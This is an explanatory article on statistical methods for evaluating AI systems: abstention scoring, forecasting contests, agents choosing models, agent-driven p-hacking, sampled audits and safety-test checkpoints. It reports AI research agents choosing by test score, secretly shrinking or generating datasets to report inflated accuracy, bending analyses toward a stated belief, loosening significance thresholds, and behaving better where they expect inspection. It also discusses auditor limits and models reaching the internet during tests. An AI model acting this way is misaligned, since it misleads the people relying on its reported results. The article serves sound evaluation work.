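The medical system described at the start answered 60 of 100 questions and got 54 right, which is 60% coverage and 90% accuracy on the questions it answered. Its accuracy on all 100 lies between 54%, if it would have gotten every skipped question wrong, and 94%, if it would have gotten them all right. Siege declined five of First Proof's ten problems in October and solved three of the others, so its bounds are 30% and 80%.

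These bounds hold regardless of why the system declined. A longer test doesn't narrow them, because their width is the share of questions declined. Extra information can. If the medical questions had four options each, blind guessing on the 40 declined questions would add about ten correct answers, for an expected accuracy of at least 64%.

Accuracy on answered questions is still useful to a patient if the released product declines questions in the same way. It is misleading if the developer made the system more cautious for the test than for its users, because users will then receive the kinds of answers that the test left out. Coverage can also change after release, since a system that declines 40% of test questions may decline far more of the harder questions that patients ask.

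### Error at each level of coverage

Many systems can give a confidence score with each answer, and the developer sets a threshold below which the system declines to answer. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, the share of questions answered, and usually raises the error rate among those answers. The *risk–coverage curve* plots that error rate against coverage for every possible threshold.

Suppose the medical system gives a best guess and a confidence for all 100 questions. Its 20 most confident answers contain one error, its top 60 contain six, and the full set contains 26. The curve then passes through 5% error at 20% coverage, 10% at 60% and 26% at 100%. A system that declines questions by replying only "I don't know", without a guess, gives the evaluator a single point instead of a curve.

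Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this area is the average error rate over evenly spaced levels of coverage. The area therefore gives 10% coverage as much weight as 90%, even though few hospitals would buy a system that answers only one question in ten. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) instead reports the highest coverage the system can reach at a fixed error rate, which suits a buyer who knows how much error is tolerable.

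The low-coverage end of the curve is noisy because it is computed from few answers. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates based on fewer than 50 answers. Even with 50 answers and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points.

### The price of a wrong answer

Under ordinary marking, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is then never the best choice, since a wrong guess scores the same as no answer. They argue that developers who train models to do well on these tests therefore encourage *hallucinations*, or plausible but false statements.

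A wrong answer can cost a user more than no answer. A nurse who gets no reply about a dose can ask a pharmacist, while a nurse who gets a wrong reply may act on it. A test can reflect this by subtracting a penalty of L points for each error and giving zero for abstaining. If the system has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the evaluator sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

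L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues give the same formula but list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. By their formula it should be 3, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

The choice of penalty can decide which system wins. Suppose a rival to the medical system answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right.

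| Score | Cautious system | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answered questions | 90% | 70% |
| Correct answers out of 100 | 54 | 70 |
| Points with a penalty of ½ | 51 | 55 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 | 48 | 40 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | 36 | −20 |

The ranking reverses at a penalty of two-thirds of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 40%. None of these scores shows which system knows more medicine. The rival's 70% falls between the cautious system's bounds of 54% and 94%. With the best guesses in the earlier example, the cautious system would have scored 74%.

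The rival's −20 is also unfair if its instructions didn't mention the penalty, because with that information it might have withheld its weakest answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question's instructions to state the threshold and the penalty. They accept that the ideal penalty depends on how much harm an error would do, which varies between users. But they argue that even a somewhat arbitrary threshold allows objective grading if it is explicit.

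Giving zero points for abstaining assumes that an unanswered question has no downside for the user. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining loses D points because a doctor has to deal with the question, then answering is worthwhile when the probability of being correct is above (L − D)/(1 + L). When L is 3, raising D from 0 to 1 lowers this threshold from 75% to 50%.

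### Refusals in factuality benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent benchmarks in 2025 and found that most still used right-or-wrong marking. Nine, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, does penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original set of 6,000 questions, which they told models to answer only when confident. The main score is

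100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Partly correct answers and refusals count as zero. Each error loses one point, so answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy but came first on the main score, with 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. A model that declined every question would have scored 0, enough for fourth place out of the 36 models tested.

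The same reversal occurred in 2026. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first for accuracy at 57%, with a main score of 20. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 55% accuracy and a main score of 33. Subtracting the main score from accuracy gives the share of questions answered wrong, which was about 37% for GPT-5.5 and 22% for Gemini. GPT-5.5 would rank higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.13 points, so nearly any user who minds wrong answers should prefer Gemini on this test.

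Artificial Analysis released a new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026, with the easiest questions removed. It lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on both measures, with 79% accuracy and a main score of 67, so a model that refused every question would no longer rank near the top.

A model that declined every question would still get the best score on the benchmark's third measure, the hallucination rate. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first at 1%. Claude Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of all questions and failed to get 21% fully right, which implies a rate above 50%, even though fewer than half its answers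 were wrong. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, so readers also need to know how often it has the right answer, which is its accuracy.

### Forecasting contests

Entrants in a forecasting contest give probabilities for future events and can often skip questions. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

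Forecasters can improve their raw average Brier score, where lower is better, by answering only easy questions. Suppose half the questions concern events with a 95% chance of happening and half concern events with a 60% chance. A forecaster who knows these chances exactly and answers every question will average about 0.144. A forecaster who answers only the easy half and wrongly gives every event an 85% chance will average about 0.058 and appear far better.

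The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. But a proper rule can still give forecasters poor incentives about whether to enter a question, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports of an earlier dispute about the forecasting site Metaculus.

**Relative scores.** Metaculus now compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the log score as the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and the Peer score as 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the others'. A tournament ranks entrants by their total Peer score, counting zero for any skipped question, and awards prizes in proportion to the square of that total. Doubling the total quadruples the prize, which encourages good forecasters to answer every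 question.

Under the Peer score, skipping a question earns zero, the same as matching the average of those who answered. Someone who expects to do worse than average can therefore gain by skipping. The score also doesn't adjust for the skill of the other entrants, although experts are harder to beat than beginners.

Because the ranking uses totals, it also depends heavily on participation. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' bots placed 33rd in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup when ranked among 1,130 people, which puts it in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 people who forecast more than 75% of the questions, which is below the middle of that group. (Metaculus itself uses "coverage" for the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecast stood, not for the share of questions answered.)

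Two entrants can be compared on only the questions that both answered. This assumes that the shared questions are typical of the rest. In Metaculus' 2024 analysis *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, one bot ranked 40th among the bots but first in head-to-head comparisons with professional forecasters. This was partly because the bot lost 383 points on a question about a music award, where it gave a 1% chance to something that happened. The head-to-head comparison left that question out because the professionals had not forecast it.

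**Difficulty adjustment.** ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives every entrant the same 500 questions in each fortnightly round, with one day to answer, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Entrants in different rounds still face different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty:

adjusted score = (p − o)² − question's difficulty + average difficulty

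For questions from prediction markets, the main leaderboard measures difficulty by the market's squared error. For questions generated from data series, a statistical model estimates difficulty from all the entrants' results. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the leaderboard has since March 2026 converted the average adjusted score to an index, 100 × (1 − √average), where higher is better.

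Subtracting the market's error is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this on 423,396 forecasts. When the market's error on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's score worsened by only 0.067. The adjustment subtracts the full 0.10, so an average forecaster gains 0.033 by answering the harder question.

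The adjustment is still much better than a raw average. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, the adjusted ranking correlated with the true one at 0.91, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score.

Comparison between entrants is weakest when they share no questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared current AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, who had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024. The institute acknowledged that extrapolating from those predictions becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, had raised the same objection in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Dominus found that correcting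 for the humans' mix of market questions barely changed their score, but that check doesn't show whether the same people would forecast as well in 2026.

An organiser can also fill in missing forecasts. ForecastBench requires forecasts on 95% of the questions and fills any gaps with 50%, according to Dominus. A 50% forecast always gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports it honestly expects a score of p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25, so they never expect to do better by skipping. The fill can understate what an absent entrant knew, especially on easy questions. The contest in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) also filled skipped questions with equal probabilities for every outcome. For entrants who started late, it filled the earlier days with the median score of the other forecasters, which assumes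 that a latecomer would have been typical.

### One forced run and one free run

An evaluator who controls the test can avoid most of these assumptions by running the same version of the system on the same questions twice, in separate sessions.

1. In the forced run, tell the system to answer every question and that a guess costs nothing. Count any remaining refusal as wrong, and report how many there were.
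2. In the free run, allow abstention and state the threshold and penalty in the instructions. Repeating this run at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% gives three points on the risk–coverage curve.
3. Report the forced accuracy beside the free run's coverage, accuracy on answered questions and penalised score.
4. Look up the forced answers to the questions that the system declined in the free run, and report how many were right.

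Suppose the medical system declines 40 questions at a threshold of 75%, and gets 20 of them right when forced to answer. Its accuracy on these questions is 50%, with a standard error of about eight points. This is well below the threshold, so the system was right to decline them as a group. If it had answered 36 correctly, it would have been too cautious, and the hospital would be sending doctors questions that the system could have answered.

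The evaluator should also compare the two runs on the 60 questions that the system chose to answer in the free run. If it got 90% of them right in that run and only 75% in the forced run, the instruction to guess probably changed how it produced answers as well as how often it answered. The forced accuracy would then be a poor estimate of how many of the questions it can answer correctly.

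## Testing agents that choose which run or checkpoint to hand in

When an agent builds fifty models and hands in one, the submitted model answers every question, so its answers have none of the visible gaps left by a system that declines questions.

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to build a model that predicts which patients will return within a month. The agent writes a training program, runs it, reads the score, changes something and tries again. Each run produces at least one candidate model, and a long run can produce many because the agent can save a checkpoint every few minutes. When the time is up, the agent submits one of them. How this choice affects the reported score depends on which data the agent used to make it.

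### Choosing on validation data or on test data

Machine-learning practitioners divide data into a *training set* for fitting each model, a *validation set* for comparing the models, and a *test set* for estimating how well the chosen model will do on new cases. An agent that picks the model with the best validation score is using the validation set as intended, but this selection inflates that score.

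Suppose the agent's fifty models all have a true accuracy of 80%, their errors are independent, and the validation set has 1,000 patients. Each validation score has a standard error of 1.26 points, so by the earlier formula the best one averages 82.8%. The chosen model averages 80% on a test set of other patients. If the agent sees all fifty test scores and uses them to choose, it will report a test score of about 82.8%, and the hospital will have no fresh data left to correct it.

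Choosing the best checkpoint from a single run inflates the score less than choosing the best of several independent models, because the checkpoints make many of the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, picking the best of 100 checkpoints would inflate the score on the same validation set by about 1.0 point, compared with 3.2 points for 100 independent models.

An evaluator can protect the test score with four measures.

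1. Divide the data into three parts before the agent starts. The agent gets the training and validation data, and the evaluator keeps the test data.
2. Store the test answers where the agent can't read them, preferably on another machine. An instruction not to look isn't enough for an agent that can open files. When Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, ran a trial without isolating their agents, they saw that agents could read one another's reports.
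3. Accept one artifact, such as a file of model weights, and score it once. The evaluator records its hash before scoring and doesn't tell the agent the result while the agent can still submit something else.
4. Log every run automatically. The *harness*, the program that runs the agent and gives it tools, should record each candidate's code, validation score and time. An agent that writes its own log can leave out its failures.

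The log shows how much searching the result required and lets an auditor check that the agent followed the other rules. It isn't needed to make the single test score unbiased.

### Two AI scientist systems that could see test scores

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined what happens when an agent's selector has access to test scores. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan experiments, run them and write papers on the results. Each system uses a *reward function* to evaluate the plan, code and results of each experiment and select which experiments to develop or report.

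The systems worked on an invented task, classifying sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that their language models couldn't have seen the answers in training. From the logs of each research project, Luo and colleagues took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They gave these five to the reward function as a control. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and vice versa. Each condition had 200 trials per system, ten for each of 20 projects.

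The table shows how often each system chose each candidate. The ranks in the first column always refer to training and validation performance.

| Training and validation rank | Agent Laboratory, control (%) | Agent Laboratory, reversed (%) | AI Scientist v2, control (%) | AI Scientist v2, reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
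| 4 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

A selector that ignored test scores would have made about the same choices in both conditions. The AI Scientist v2 chose the fifth candidate in 49% of the reversed trials, where that candidate had the best test score and the worst results on everything else. Agent Laboratory's choices also shifted, so it gave test scores some weight, but it picked that candidate only 10% of the time, half as often as random choice would. It still chose the candidate with the best training and validation results most often. Luo and colleagues conclude that both systems favour strong test performance, but the evidence is much stronger for The AI Scientist v2.

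The 200 trials also provide less information than 200 independent observations would, because they repeat only 20 projects, but the paper's significance tests treat them as independent. A careful researcher might reject a model that did well in validation and badly on the test, since the mismatch could reveal a bug. The researcher would then need new data to estimate the accuracy of whichever model is left, because the test scores influenced the decision.

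Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data, but both sometimes changed the data they were supposed to use. In one experiment, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported at least 97% accuracy in four of 20 runs. It had cut down the dataset or generated its own, and its papers didn't always disclose this.

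The systems also influenced which benchmarks they were tested on. When Luo and colleagues asked them to choose four of 20 datasets, 18% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the researchers also showed it the best previous score on each dataset, that share rose to 47%. Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four datasets on the list, regardless of how the list was ordered.

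### What an auditor can see in the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of fault, including selection by test score. For each fault, it judged 200 cases, and half of these were faulty, including some where the researchers had inserted the fault by hand. The auditor classified 51% of cases correctly from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

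For selection by test score, the auditor's accuracy rose from 53.5% with the paper alone to 70% with the logs and code. The share of faulty projects it flagged rose from 32% to 67%, but it also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound projects in both cases. If only one project in ten were faulty, about 22% of the projects it flagged would actually be faulty, even with the logs and code. A journal could use such an auditor to decide which papers a person should examine, but not to reject papers.

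Even a complete log may not show whether a choice was reasonable. *ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026) audited how simple scripted rules, rather than language-model agents, chose which experiment to run next. One rule deliberately chose experiments that looked uninformative. With 96 pilot runs of each option, the most sensitive audit showed that 121 of that rule's 960 choices were poor and left the other 839 unresolved. This was mainly because the audit made many comparisons at once and so needed stronger evidence for each, though noise in the pilot results also contributed.

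Newer agents use much stronger models than the two 2025 systems that Luo and colleagues tested, but a stronger model doesn't remove the flaw if the harness still gives the selector test scores. Much of the later work on agents that build models uses a benchmark that withholds those scores.

### The submission gap on MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents offline on 75 past Kaggle contests. An agent trains models on the contest data and submits predictions, and the benchmark checks whether the predictions would have won a medal against the original human entrants. The best agent in 2024 won medals in 16.9% of the contests. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76.0% from one run of the benchmark, with 48 hours per contest. It notes that the official leaderboard excludes submissions that used feedback from the test set.

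Researchers can compare the candidate an agent submitted with the one that would have scored best on the test. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) call the first *self-selected* and the second *oracle-selected*. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) found a large performance gap between the two. Some of the same researchers reported in a follow-up that oracle selection raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

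Better selection could close only part of that gap, because the oracle's score is the highest of a set of noisy test scores. In the hospital example, an oracle would score 2.8 points higher than the agent on a 1,000-patient test, even though all fifty models are equally good.

Brilliantov and colleagues measured the gap for several ways of organising agents. These results come from 14 contests, with 24 hours for each. The agents all used the same language model, GLM 5.2, and never saw a test score. A percentile is the share of human entries that the agent beat.

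| Set-up | Medal rate, self-selected (%) | Medal rate, oracle (%) | Percentile, self-selected | Percentile, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent in one long session | 55.7 | 60.4 | 66.5 | 69.3 |
| Three agents working separately | 52.4 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 71.8 |
| Three agents that message each other | 33.3 | 53.0 | 58.9 | 68.6 |

The three set-ups look similar when scored by oracle percentile, but the agents that exchanged messages had a far lower self-selected medal rate than the single agent, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. These agents produced candidates good enough for a medal in 53% of cases but submitted one in only 33%. A buyer who saw only the oracle figure could therefore choose the worst of the three set-ups. Brilliantov and colleagues use self-selected scores by default on MLE-bench, but on a second benchmark, NatureBench, they report how often the oracle's choice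 beat the best published result.

The gap also depends on how the agent validates its candidates. On a larger set of contests, picking the best of many fresh attempts fell 6.8 percentile points short of the oracle, while a single long session fell 1.9 short. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that an agent in one session keeps using the same validation procedure, which makes its scores comparable. An agent that starts afresh may split the data differently each time, so the attempt with the easiest validation set can win.

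*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent system that fixes this procedure in advance. The system splits the available labelled data once and gives the agents 80% for training. It uses another 10% to guide the search, showing the agents each candidate's score but not the answers. It uses the last 10% only to pick the final submission. A separate container does all the scoring, and neither the agents nor the program that directs them receives any result from the contest's test set.

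With this protocol, the system reached the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72. Its gap to the oracle was about four percentile points. Without the protocol, agents reported their own validation scores, and the system stayed near the 56th or 57th percentile at both times. The gains stated in the paper's text, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, are slightly smaller than these table values imply.

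One comparison helps to separate the effects of the protocol's several changes. Picking the final submission with the search data worked almost as well as picking it with the 10% of data held back for that choice. The benefit therefore came mostly from consistent scoring outside the agents' control. Hambardzumyan and colleagues had also seen bugs in agents' scoring code that produced perfect validation scores and ruined the rest of the search. They conclude that noisy evaluation contributed more than overfitting to the validation data to the decline over long searches in earlier work. They add that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing time.

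### When agents disagree without selecting

An agent that analyses data for a social scientist or a doctor also tries many candidates and reports one. Each candidate is a *specification*, a particular choice of variables, exclusions and statistical model. Usually no test set can show which specification is right, because nobody knows the true effect.

Agents often reach different answers even when none of them favours a result. Gao and Xiao gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same ten years of trading data for a large stock-market fund. When asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found that it grew about 6.1% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found that it fell about 4.6% a year. Both answers can be correct because the fund's share price rose. Another question specified what to measure, the quoted gap between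 buying and selling prices. All 150 agents found that this gap had declined, and the middle half of their estimates spanned only 0.43 percentage points.

An evaluator can reduce this variation between agents by defining the question more precisely, but making the agents agree is not enough. When Gao and Xiao showed the agents the five highest-rated reports, estimates converged sharply on several questions, partly because agents copied the measures in those reports. Of 87 agents that had used one measure of market efficiency, 62 switched to another. Written reviews from other AI agents had barely changed the spread of estimates.

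The variation between analyses becomes selective reporting when someone looks at the results before deciding which to publish. The median analysis in the first stage cost $3.17, so a fund manager could buy 150 for about $500 and show clients only one that found growth.

### Agents and p-hacking

In 2026, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran 640 analysis sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results. But *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that other explicit prompts led agents to inflate their estimates in earlier studies, whereas prompts that only indicated a preferred direction had modest effects.

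Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief can be enough. They gave each agent one of four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and one of two opposing beliefs about the answer. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 specifications, in ten rounds of ten, and chose one to report. There were 20 agents for each belief on each question, or 160 in all.

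On the immigration question, the average estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 0.020. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 0.028 on the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, the agent groups still differed by 0.008, which must have come from the agents' choices.

According to the logs, the groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, then drifted apart as each agent decided what to try next. For example, one agent accepted a negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support, while another with the opposite belief treated a similar estimate as a sign that the model needed more controls. The final choice of what to report widened the gap further, but an evaluator who checks only that choice would miss the earlier drift.

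An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of three human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined. They read summaries of the reported specification but did not see the other 99 specifications, so they could judge whether an analysis was defensible but not why the agent had chosen it.

Reading full transcripts helps, but it doesn't remove the effect. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with agents that had different attitudes to the hypothesis. An AI auditor with the transcripts rejected 21% to 23% of the runs by agents that were neutral or merely expected a certain answer, and more than half of the runs by agents told to look for confirmation. Among the runs that passed, the share supporting the hypothesis still differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical agents and those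 most strongly urged to confirm it.

Bertran and colleagues found only modest differences between agents told a hypothesis was plausible and agents told it was implausible. Miao and colleagues report a stronger effect of belief, possibly because they required each agent to fit 100 specifications before choosing, which gave a mild preference many chances to influence the result.

An agent can also get a null result by choosing an imprecise analysis. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no link. Each reported the result it was told to find, using the same health survey. The first estimated that a rise of 10 units in vitamin D goes with a drop of 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire. The second estimated a rise of 0.005 points, with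 a confidence interval from a drop of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060. That interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the second agent did not show that there was no link.

Selection can affect the written conclusion even when it doesn't change the numbers. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that telling agents to pick the result closest to the hypothesis barely changed their estimates. But Claude Code almost always followed the instruction in its written verdicts, and in one run it loosened its threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. An evaluator therefore has to compare the verdict with the rule the agent stated at the start.

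Some benchmarks reward this kind of selection. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents scored points for matching published results. Telling them to pick the analyses closest to the original paper raised accuracy from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from 93.4% to 94.1% for Claude Code.

### Replaying the search

A researcher can limit such selection by registering the analysis in advance, as Thomas and colleagues propose for studies that use language models. If an agent has already searched through analyses, an evaluator can repeat the search, which is impossible with a human analyst who remembers the data. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes replaying the agent's workflow on altered versions of the data to correct the agent's *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there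 were no effect.

Suppose an agent searches many specifications and reports a p-value of 0.01. The evaluator makes 1,000 versions of the dataset with no real effect and runs the same search on each. If 180 of these searches end with a p-value of 0.01 or lower, the corrected p-value is about 0.18. The correction covers only the search that the evaluator replays, so the corrected value will still be too low if the researcher ran twenty sessions and disclosed one.

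Miao and colleagues propose a different measure, the *m-value*, which keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. It is the probability that another plausible analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents produce and log many analyses. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the distribution from the agents' analyses. That suggests people chose their analyses selectively, but they may also use reasonable methods that agents rarely try. None of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents measured change from one period to the next, a common choice among human researchers.

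### Review points and unflagged work

An agent that works for days may ask a person to inspect only some of its actions. The errors found at these review points are weak evidence about the rest of the work.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and flags 50 for review, and the reviewers find 10 errors among them. An evaluator then audits a random 100 of the 950 unflagged actions and finds 3 more. The estimated error rate among unflagged actions is 3%, so

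estimated total errors = 10 + 950 × 3/100 = 38.5

The best estimate is therefore about 38 errors, not 10 or 13. The agent's flags are informative, since 20% of the flagged actions were wrong compared with about 3% of the others, but the agent flagged only about a quarter of the errors.

The estimate is rough because it is based on only three errors found in the audit. The 95% confidence interval for the total is 17 to 88 errors. If the evaluator audited 400 unflagged actions and found 12 errors, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to roughly 26 to 51. Even if an audit of 100 found no errors, the unflagged work could easily contain two dozen.

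The evaluator can audit risky actions more heavily if the estimate corrects for the different checking rates. Suppose 150 of the unflagged actions are payments and 800 are routine edits. The evaluator checks 60 payments and finds 4 errors, then checks 40 edits and finds 1. Each payment error represents 150/60 = 2.5 errors and each editing error represents 800/40 = 20, so the estimate for the unflagged work is 4 × 2.5 + 1 × 20 = 30 errors. Adding up the five errors found would not account for how few of the edits the evaluator checked.

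The evaluator should draw the sample after the agent has finished, from a log that the agent can't edit. If the agent knows which actions someone will check, it can take more care with those. An agent can also bias the result by choosing when it is inspected. If a coding agent asks for review only when its tests pass, the reviewer will see only versions that pass. Saving copies of the program at random times, without telling the agent when, lets the reviewer see its state between those requests.

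## Choosing model versions and runs for safety tests

Auditing a random sample of an agent's actions shows how often the agent goes wrong. A random sample is much less useful for finding out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network. One confirmed break-in in 200 attempts is enough to show that the model can do it.

### The strongest result for a capability

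Suppose a developer tests three checkpoints of a new model on a staged break-in. The checkpoints succeed on 2%, 10% and 4% of attempts, and the developer plans to release the last one. Although the average success rate is only about 5%, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts with the released checkpoint has a 1 − 0.96^20 = 56% chance of at least one success. With the strongest checkpoint, the chance would be 88%.

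The strongest checkpoint matters even if no customer ever uses it, because the developer's own staff may already be using it. It also shows what the training method can produce, and someone might recover its skills by training the released model a little further. The evaluator should therefore report the best result across all versions and realistic numbers of attempts, alongside the other results.

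Taking the maximum of several noisy scores again creates a winner's curse, so the top checkpoint will tend to look more dangerous than it is. In a danger test this errs on the side of caution, but it can still lead to unwarranted restrictions on the model. If the top checkpoint only just crosses a threshold, the evaluator can test it again on new questions. A confirmed break-in doesn't need this correction, because it shows that the model can break in at least sometimes.

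### How many runs a rare failure needs

If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 0.1% failure | Chance of seeing a 0.01% failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A developer who sees no failures in 100 runs has learned little about rare failures. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A model that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day.

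The number of different situations matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose the failure rate averages 0.1% because one prompt in 1,000 always triggers the failure and the rest never do. A developer who tries ten random prompts 100 times each makes 1,000 runs but has only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure.

### Random samples of real use for a rate

To estimate how often a deployed model misbehaves, the evaluator should randomly sample real conversations with the version customers use. If reviewers find dangerous advice in 6 of 3,000 sampled conversations, the estimated rate is 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.44%.

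Stress tests can't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said its tests used simulated high-stakes situations "rather than ordinary use cases", according to VentureBeat. If a model misbehaves in 30 of 100 such scenarios, the 30% rate depends on how hard the researchers tried to provoke it. Another team could write milder scenarios and get 5% from the same model.

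A search for bad cases doesn't give their rate either, because it misses some. In 2026, Anthropic had an AI agent search its test transcripts for security incidents in which models had reached the real internet. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

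Even a search that large finds only incidents that its first filter flags. Anthropic could estimate how many it missed by having people read a random sample of the transcripts the filter did not flag. That estimate would still not show how often the released model misbehaves with customers, because most of the transcripts came from tests and training.

### Tested versions and released versions

Developers often give outside testers an early checkpoint so that the testers have time to work before the launch. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside testers had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. The launch candidates provide better evidence than early checkpoints about what customers will get.

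OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), a document describing the models' abilities and risks, includes results from hacking exercises. OpenAI gave o3 12 attempts at each task and reported the share of tasks it completed at least once, a measure called pass@12. This measure suits an attacker who can retry, but it would overstate how often a single attempt works.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for its system card, released in July 2026. It compared the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints, testing for strategic deception, sabotage and *scheming* (covertly pursuing aims that the developer doesn't share). Comparing checkpoints can reveal a tendency that appeared or faded late in training, which a test of one version would miss.

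Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes something close to the maximum rule. Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, including some trained to be helpful without the usual safety training, and sampled each snapshot several times on agent tasks. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so when Anthropic judged the models' dangerous capabilities, it counted the scores that any snapshot had achieved.

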